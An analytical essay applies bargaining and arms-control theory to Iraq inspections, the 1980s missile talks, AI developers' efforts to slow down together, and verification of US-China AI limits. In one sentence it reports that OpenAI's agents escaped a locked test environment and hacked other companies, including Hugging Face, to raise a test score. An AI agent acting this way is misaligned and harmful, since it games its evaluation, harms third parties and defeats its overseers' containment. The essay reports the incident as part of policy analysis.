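After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. If Iraq had disarmed for good and proved it in exchange for an end to sanctions and attacks, both sides would have been better off than they were after the American invasion of 2003.

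The United States could not check from a distance whether Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and it concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A lack of evidence therefore did not reassure American intelligence agencies. In 2002, they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, but they based this almost entirely on presumption.

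Thorough inspections were dangerous for Saddam because the United States was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

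Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, even though some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. This misreading was an irrational obstacle to the extent that officials ignored a good alternative explanation. Even if officials had understood the obstruction correctly, the United States would still have needed access to the palaces, and Saddam would still have had reason to refuse.

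Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is hard to establish. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002 and gave them wide access, and the United States still invaded four months later. By then, some American leaders may have wanted a new government in Baghdad whatever the inspectors found.

### Missiles in Europe, 1980–87

Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union over intermediate-range nuclear missiles failed once before they succeeded. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles were smaller and their launchers could move at night. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the Americans would use the inspections to study its other weapons. American officials eventually decided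 they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have had access to stealth technology and other secrets.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 and eliminated all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Both knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the inspections did not have to be perfect to make cheating unattractive.

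The comparison is useful because the weapons and the countries were the same in both rounds. But the Soviet leadership changed as well as the inspection procedure. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, and he may have thought the risk of spying was smaller because he already wanted a deal. Officials who dislike a treaty also have reason to exaggerate that risk, so their memoranda are imperfect evidence of what stopped them from agreeing.

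According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflicts they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures the rivals' total spending, and the trade-off may not have caused all of it. The evidence also comes from only three settings, two of them long rivalries between great powers.

### Whether there was a deal to miss

Some sceptics think arms control usually fails because there is nothing to agree on, which would make failed talks deadlocks. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that states with hostile aims will not limit the weapons they consider critical to those aims. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. A deal could leave it with the same advantage at lower cost to both sides, if each could be sure the other was complying.

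NIPP's stronger objection is that the United States is reluctant to call out violations, because doing so could end the agreement, and often keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters cheating because a response is certain to follow. If governments often ignore violations, better inspections will not be enough to deter cheating.

Governments may also enter talks hoping to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Governments that want an advantage can still reach a deal, but if both sides insist on one, their demands may be incompatible even when inspection is easy. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) therefore examines why adversaries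 negotiate at all, as well as the technical problem of proving compliance without helping spies.

Where inspection is the obstacle, Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep the rest secret. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but the CIA still got its agents onto their teams.

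## What AI developers have said and done about slowing down together

Rival AI companies now face an arms control problem, as rival governments do. Leaders of several companies that build the most capable AI systems say the industry is moving too fast to be safe, but each company is reluctant to slow down while the others keep going.

### From an ignored letter to a conditional offer

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on technologies that could threaten human survival, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to a lack of trust, since no company could be confident that the others would follow.

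Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of the day could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He writes that slowing down to make them safer would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

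If Felstead is right, the companies missed a deal, but if most of their leaders thought as Amodei did, no deal was possible because there was no bargaining range. Amodei wrote three years later and had a record to defend, but he did not use the chance to blame his rivals.

By January 2026, the leaders were blaming their rivals for the lack of a slowdown. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei said he would also like more time, but that an enforceable agreement with rival countries would be very hard to get. He added that if those countries could not buy advanced chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

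In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted. It warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier (the most advanced level of AI) did the same and everyone could verify it. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree beforehand on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

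### What the employees asked for

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that intense competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

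The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list, counted 267 anonymous signers among them. The total reached 1,224 a day later, and SmarterX later reported more than 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough tally in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

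Even the signers wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the labs would design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signers, said they did not want a pause. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to use it.

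### Pauses, endorsements and an accord

OpenAI slowed its model development on its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

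Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws called on the laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

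In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wanted to allow enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, not to halt training. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours.

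OpenAI stopped again eight days later, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

During that pause, on 29 September, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six companies and describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026), but it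 creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He still wanted development to slow down, and he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

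### Which game the developers are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' choice about whether to slow down as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each expect a payoff of 30 if both race, after allowing for the risk of disaster, and 50 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 10 and the other gets 80. Both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

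The game depends on how the developers see the danger. If a developer that raced alone would probably lose control of its own system, racing alone might be worth only 45, and neither developer would want to race if the other slowed down. This is a stag hunt, in which each developer needs only enough assurance that the other will slow down. But if one of them thinks delay does more harm than good, and values a joint slowdown at only 25, the two are deadlocked.

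Anthropic's reasons for not pausing alone fit the prisoner's dilemma. One is that progress could go unseen. The company writes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs also have ordinary uses. Another is that nobody could enforce a promise to stop, while the incentive to break it quietly would be enormous. As with arms inspections, a deal would hold only if outsiders were likely enough to catch a cheat. In the example, if both developers went back to racing after a cheat was caught and got 30, the chance of catching one would have to be at least 60 percent.

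The threat to resume racing deters a cheat only if the others can catch up. Anthropic fears that a company that continued while others paused could take the lead. If a hidden run produced a system that quickly improved itself, the cheat might still be far ahead when the others found out. If its position were worth 55 even then, cheating would be better than the 50 from keeping the deal, however good the inspectors were. Amodei reasons similarly about foreign competitors, arguing that American companies can safely give up no more time than their lead over Chinese ones.

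OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest version of this argument, that no company can slow down alone. But they lasted about two weeks each, and the first covered only part of the company's training. They show that a leading developer can accept a short delay when it is worried about its own systems, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

Some of the reluctance to slow down may come from mistaken beliefs. Felstead suggests that each laboratory may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they cannot all be right. This belief resembles the self-serving bias in the Texas lawsuit experiments. Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards may be an example, though Anthropic may have been right. Amodei seems aware of the danger, since he urges every company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

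Companies may also have underestimated how many of their rivals wanted to slow down. Schulman valued the employees' letter partly because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could be enough to change what companies do if they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants to race whatever the others do.

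### Whether everyone wants to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, may not want a slowdown on any terms. On the day his chief scientist signed the letter, he said that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. If he thinks AI is safer when many people have it, he could prefer the race to a joint slowdown, even with better inspections.

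The remarks do not settle the question, because they are more about who controls AI than how fast it develops. Zuckerberg might reject a body that restricts the release of models but accept a limit on the largest training runs. At the White House in September, he backed several layers of auditing, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. So he finds some agreements acceptable, though perhaps none that would slow him down.

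One unwilling company does not necessarily stop the others from slowing down. If it is well behind, they can slow down until it catches up. If it is level with them, they need either its consent or a law that makes it slow down too. They could in theory offer it something in return, but competition law is meant to prevent companies from paying a competitor to hold back its products.

Like Zuckerberg, Amodei has doubts about stopping. His November essay gives three objections to a pause: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on rivals, so a perfectly verified agreement might persuade him to go more slowly but would not remove his other reasons for continuing.

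Money also affects what each company would accept. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet Berkowitz suggests the choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". If so, a moderate slowdown could still be within the bargaining range, particularly if no company lost its place to another.

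### Three ideas about who should be in charge

In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each had a detailed proposal for regulating the most advanced models. All three wanted outsiders to test these models before the public could use them. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* explains that they differed over who should make the final decision.

Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify companies and countries, and those that complied would get access to models and markets.

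Hassabis preferred something closer to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the industry would pay for the new body, but most of its board members would be independent. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

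This is a bargaining problem in Fearon's sense, since the men may all prefer any of the three arrangements to none but rank the three differently. The choice would affect their companies' interests, because a federal agency could stop a release that an industry body might allow, and an international forum would give its American leaders influence over foreign competitors.

However, there is little sign that this disagreement has prevented a deal. Altman publicly praised Hassabis's plan, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". None of the three has bound himself to his own version. Hassabis's body could eventually gain much of the power that Amodei wants to grant immediately, so the two could compromise on how soon its tests become compulsory.

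The three have agreed on a direction, but they may find the details harder to settle. To carry out a slowdown, they would need to define "slow", and a rule based on computing power would hurt different companies from one based on the months between releases. Fearon's point about later enforcement applies here too. Companies that doubt anyone will enforce a slowdown have little reason to fight over its details, so the three may agree now partly because a binding agreement is still far off.

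### When the law forbids the deal

Courts enforce ordinary deals such as a used-car sale, but they could be an obstacle to AI companies that agree to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves (*per se*), whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a joint pause looks very much like one, since competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

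Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people other than the buyers and sellers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and treble damages, which means that if a pause cost customers $100 million, the companies could owe them $300 million.

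How much risk the companies would run depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. There are several ways to set this up:

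- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but a court could still object that one company's failed test holds back another company's products.
- The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other. This is the riskiest form.
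- Congress requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. The legal problem then largely disappears, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

Features such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also help prove an illegal agreement. Government guidance could reduce the legal uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and commenters have asked them in several submissions to protect joint work on AI safety.

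Competition law does not explain why a company does not slow down on its own, publish its safety tests or admit outside inspectors. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Altman's view in September that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Both can be right, because Altman was talking about a company acting alone, while Amodei was talking about agreements between companies.

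### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

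Embedded evaluators mainly address the problem of unseen progress. They resemble the third party that Coe and Vaynman suggested for arms control. A company could let METR inspect a training run without showing its methods to a competitor. Evaluators may also correct a company's overly favorable view of its own safety, if the company listens to them.

Outside observers cannot punish a company that breaks a promise, and they see only the companies that let them in. Companies would still be tempted by the prospect of a permanent lead. It is also easier to check how fast a company is developing AI than to check whether that pace is slow enough. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of any restraint would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

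Conditional pledges address the fear of slowing down alone. If every frontier developer made Anthropic's offer and could check the others, none would have to go first without protection. But an offer to slow down once others have verifiably done so can leave everyone waiting, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs could, unless somebody is willing to go first. Anthropic did go first on admitting evaluators, committing to it unconditionally. Altman promised to follow, and OpenAI had signed its agreements by mid-November. A similar first step on speed would be harder, because a developer gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by losing months of progress.

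Anthropic also wrote in its pledge only that it would "expect" to slow down, which leaves it room to decide later that its rivals have not done enough. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, instead describes pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. A company that made its next training run depend on meeting such a standard could act without waiting for others, and competition law would be less likely to prevent this.

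Government enforcement would help most. A law could punish companies that cheated, remove the antitrust problem and bind a company like Meta whether or not it wanted to slow down. Nolan reports that many people in the laboratories want a neutral referee who would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But a law would not bind developers abroad, and somebody would still have to choose its terms. Large companies also have the lawyers and staff to handle certification, so rules written with their help could keep smaller competitors out. For now the White House has chosen a voluntary accord, though Open Magazine reports that it is considering making the promises legally binding.

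### Constraint or excuse

Some critics do not believe that rivals are what keeps AI companies from slowing down. "They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the companies behind the July letter. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeals were a bid for favourable regulation or an election trick. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He also questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

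The companies say that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic writes that a unilateral pause would change who leads but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. This may be true, but a company that had no intention of slowing down would say the same, so we can't tell from the statement whether a company is willing to slow down.

A company's conduct is better evidence than its statements of whether it sincerely wants to slow down. A sincere company can be expected to take the steps that rivals cannot exploit, such as naming in advance the test results that would make it stop. It would also support laws that bind it while it is ahead, when it has the most to lose from them. If its competitors met its conditions, it would slow down as promised instead of adding new conditions. A company that uses its rivals as an excuse would tend to keep its conditions vague,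 or favour rules that mainly burden smaller firms.

By these standards the record is mixed. OpenAI accepted real delays, and Altman said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But it paused after its systems had escaped control, when stopping was also in its own interest. Anthropic let evaluators in before any law required it to, and Amodei says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

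Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's reason for staying ahead. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. He concedes that this also works from second place, though less well, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic could therefore slow down somewhat and keep much of its influence. If it never did so, even with a comfortable lead, the critics would have a stronger case.

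The most telling evidence would come from a case where one company slowed down and another could safely do the same. August was a poor test because OpenAI's pause was partial, no embedded evaluators were there to confirm it, and Anthropic had asked for all developers near the frontier to take part. METR now has people inside both companies, so the next time one of them pauses, the other will find it harder to say that it had no way to confirm the pause.

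## Whether states can agree on limits to AI

A US law could make every American developer slow down, but it would not bind a laboratory in China. Lasting limits on the most advanced AI would need an agreement between governments, above all those of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Such an agreement could fail for the same structural reasons as earlier ones: a coming shift in power, uncertainty about what the other side has, or inspections that reveal too much. One of the governments may also not want limits at all.

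### Whether a lead in AI could start a war

Suppose the United States were about to build AGI. China might expect that the United States could soon demand whatever it liked, and might therefore attack while it still could. An American promise to share the benefits would not help much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes that a rival's AI will soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. His paper is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

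Fearon, whose model of preventive war describes this kind of situation, argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to shift power that far. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even a country that grew enormously rich from AGI could not safely conquer it.

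To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to enable either a surprise attack that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

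The disagreement is about how large the shift in power would be. In Powell's model, a shift leads to war only if the growth in what the rising side could take by force exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. A nuclear war would be so destructive that these savings are very large. Suppose that all income from now on is worth 10, that a war now would leave each country with 2, and that income a year from now is worth 0.9 times as much as income today. China would then have reason to attack only if AGI would let the United States secure at least about 8.9 of the 10 by force a year later. The United States might be able to secure that much if AGI had disarmed China, but it could expect far less from a war if China could still destroy American cities.

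Fearon's case about invasion is persuasive, but he allows for smaller shifts. Better targeting, for example, could help China disable American forces in the region and seize Taiwan. His argument also relies on the defender having time to respond. New submarines and command systems take years to build, and AI may improve faster.

The danger of nuclear war also deters sabotage less than open attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor, lists cyberattacks, assassinations and damage to power supplies among the ways to slow a rival's AI programme. Some of these would be cheap and hard to trace. A state might therefore try one to prevent a shift in power much too small to justify a war, and the victim might retaliate.

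### When believing in a shift is enough

Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought that AGI would disarm China would have the same motive to attack as one who was right. AI companies may encourage such mistakes, because predictions of enormous power attract investors. Mueller advises a country that is ahead in AI not to exaggerate the military value of AGI.

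If the leader ignored good advice from Chinese scientists, the false belief would be an irrational obstacle. But the evidence might exist only inside American laboratories, and the United States might be unable to prove it had no such weapon without exposing its most valuable systems. In that case the leader could hold the same false belief without making any error in reasoning.

China may not want to attack American AI laboratories, because an attack would interrupt research it could copy. It could let American companies pay for the expensive work, then try to put the results to better use.

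The United States could also try to reassure China. One proposal is to leave American data centres open to attack, so that China would know it could respond if the United States abused its lead. But this conflicts with protecting the data centres from sabotage, and most of them belong to private companies that would have little interest in leaving them exposed.

### Ambiguity or speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when each state is unsure what the other has. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Progress in AI is harder to see than missiles because much of it consists of data and code. Kreps proposes shortening this period by developing AGI quickly and letting rivals follow the progress, for instance by publishing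 test results and figures for computing power. She also hopes AGI will help governments predict how rivals will react in a crisis.

Brundage sees speed as the problem. He notes that companies once held back some models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Armed forces under similar pressure might hand more decisions to automated systems, which could escalate a clash before any human understood what was happening.

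Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. A fast race in secret would leave governments just as ignorant, with less time to learn more. She assumes that states will be fairly open, but admits that a state may lose by disclosing its progress while its rival hides its own. Speed could also make the commitment problem worse, because a fast shift in power leaves less time for diplomacy, as Quek concluded from Japan's decision for war in 1941.

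The two also disagreed about timing. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, which fits Brundage's forecast much better. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, so they have little reason to hurry through it.

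### Why military AI is hard to inspect

A limit on military AI is of little use if inspectors can't tell which AI is military. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look alike and AI is spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces. Software that plans deliveries, for example, can also plan an attack. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell military from civilian AI would also learn a great deal about the rest of the country's economy and military. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about the rest of a country's military. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in earlier arms control talks, but it is especially severe for AI.

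Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel with common technical rules. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, use special chips or run on separate networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the rules before members sold them advanced military AI.

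Policy choices have made military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology in the past. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and civilian space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government had made the change for arms control.

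Companies may have commercial reasons to join the cartel. The American chemical industry accepted the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are also large customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if any secret lead were short, cheating brought only a limited advantage, and the rules did not expose important company secrets. If AGI gave the first country to build it a decisive advantage, the cartel would probably collapse. The cartel therefore depends on Fearon being roughly right about the size of the shift.

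A state that wanted to hide a military system could also leave the watermark off. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine systems the state described as civilian, which is the intrusive inspection the cartel was supposed to avoid. Even a cartel that worked would only separate military AI from civilian AI, without slowing the development of either.

Brundage is more hopeful about inspection. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could try to account for how most of the chips had been used, leaving only a little "dark compute", or unexplained computing power. But he concedes that nobody is likely to be able to tell from outside whether a data centre's work is civilian or military.

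### What one treaty would reveal and cost

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, gives an idea of what thorough inspection would involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until they can do so safely. The halt might last for decades.

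The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. This is a strict limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times the maximum.

Inspectors would need to know several things that governments and companies now keep to themselves:

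- **Where the chips are.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants.
- **What the chips are doing.** Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the machines, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.
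- **How companies train their models.** Permitted runs above the lower limit could use only approved methods, so inspectors would have to check the methods.
- **What researchers are working on.** The treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would interview the people with the necessary skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

The ban on research may be the hardest part to accept, but without it the limit on computing power would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few for the run to be monitored.

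Inspectors need to see more to enforce a ban on research than a limit on computing. They can check compliance with a computing limit by measuring how much computation a machine has done, which need not reveal what the model can do. But they can't enforce a research ban without recognising new methods, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

Researchers are looking for ways to reduce this exposure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) stresses that past inspection methods had to avoid leaks that endangered security, and that AI companies must also protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and users' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors can enter the data centres without seeing the military sites. States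 would have to do this before they needed the treaty. Better procedures made a deal on missiles in Europe possible in 1987, and they might do the same for AI.

Even perfect inspection would leave a commitment problem. The treaty lets countries keep their chips for running existing AI, so a country that withdrew could quickly resume training. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might make such a breakout take ten years or more, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of today's AI.

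Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and then possibly stronger measures. The full draft of the agreement (2025) also obliges members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. These measures might work against a small country. But if the United States or China left the treaty, its nuclear weapons would protect it from enforcement, just as Fearon expects them to protect it from a rival with AGI.

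Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They consider all this better than a 10 percent chance of human extinction. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a few years' delay would be enough, could reasonably reject the treaty. By their account, verification would be practical if governments acted soon, and the immediate obstacle is a lack of political will.

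### Two models of the race

How much a government wants limits depends on how it weighs the danger of AI against the value of getting it first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, presents a simple model of this tradeoff. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and one or the other is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

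A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game much like the stag hunt.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so that accelerating alone brings an extra 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives the two countries' payoffs for a low and a high cost of catastrophe.

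| Choices | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
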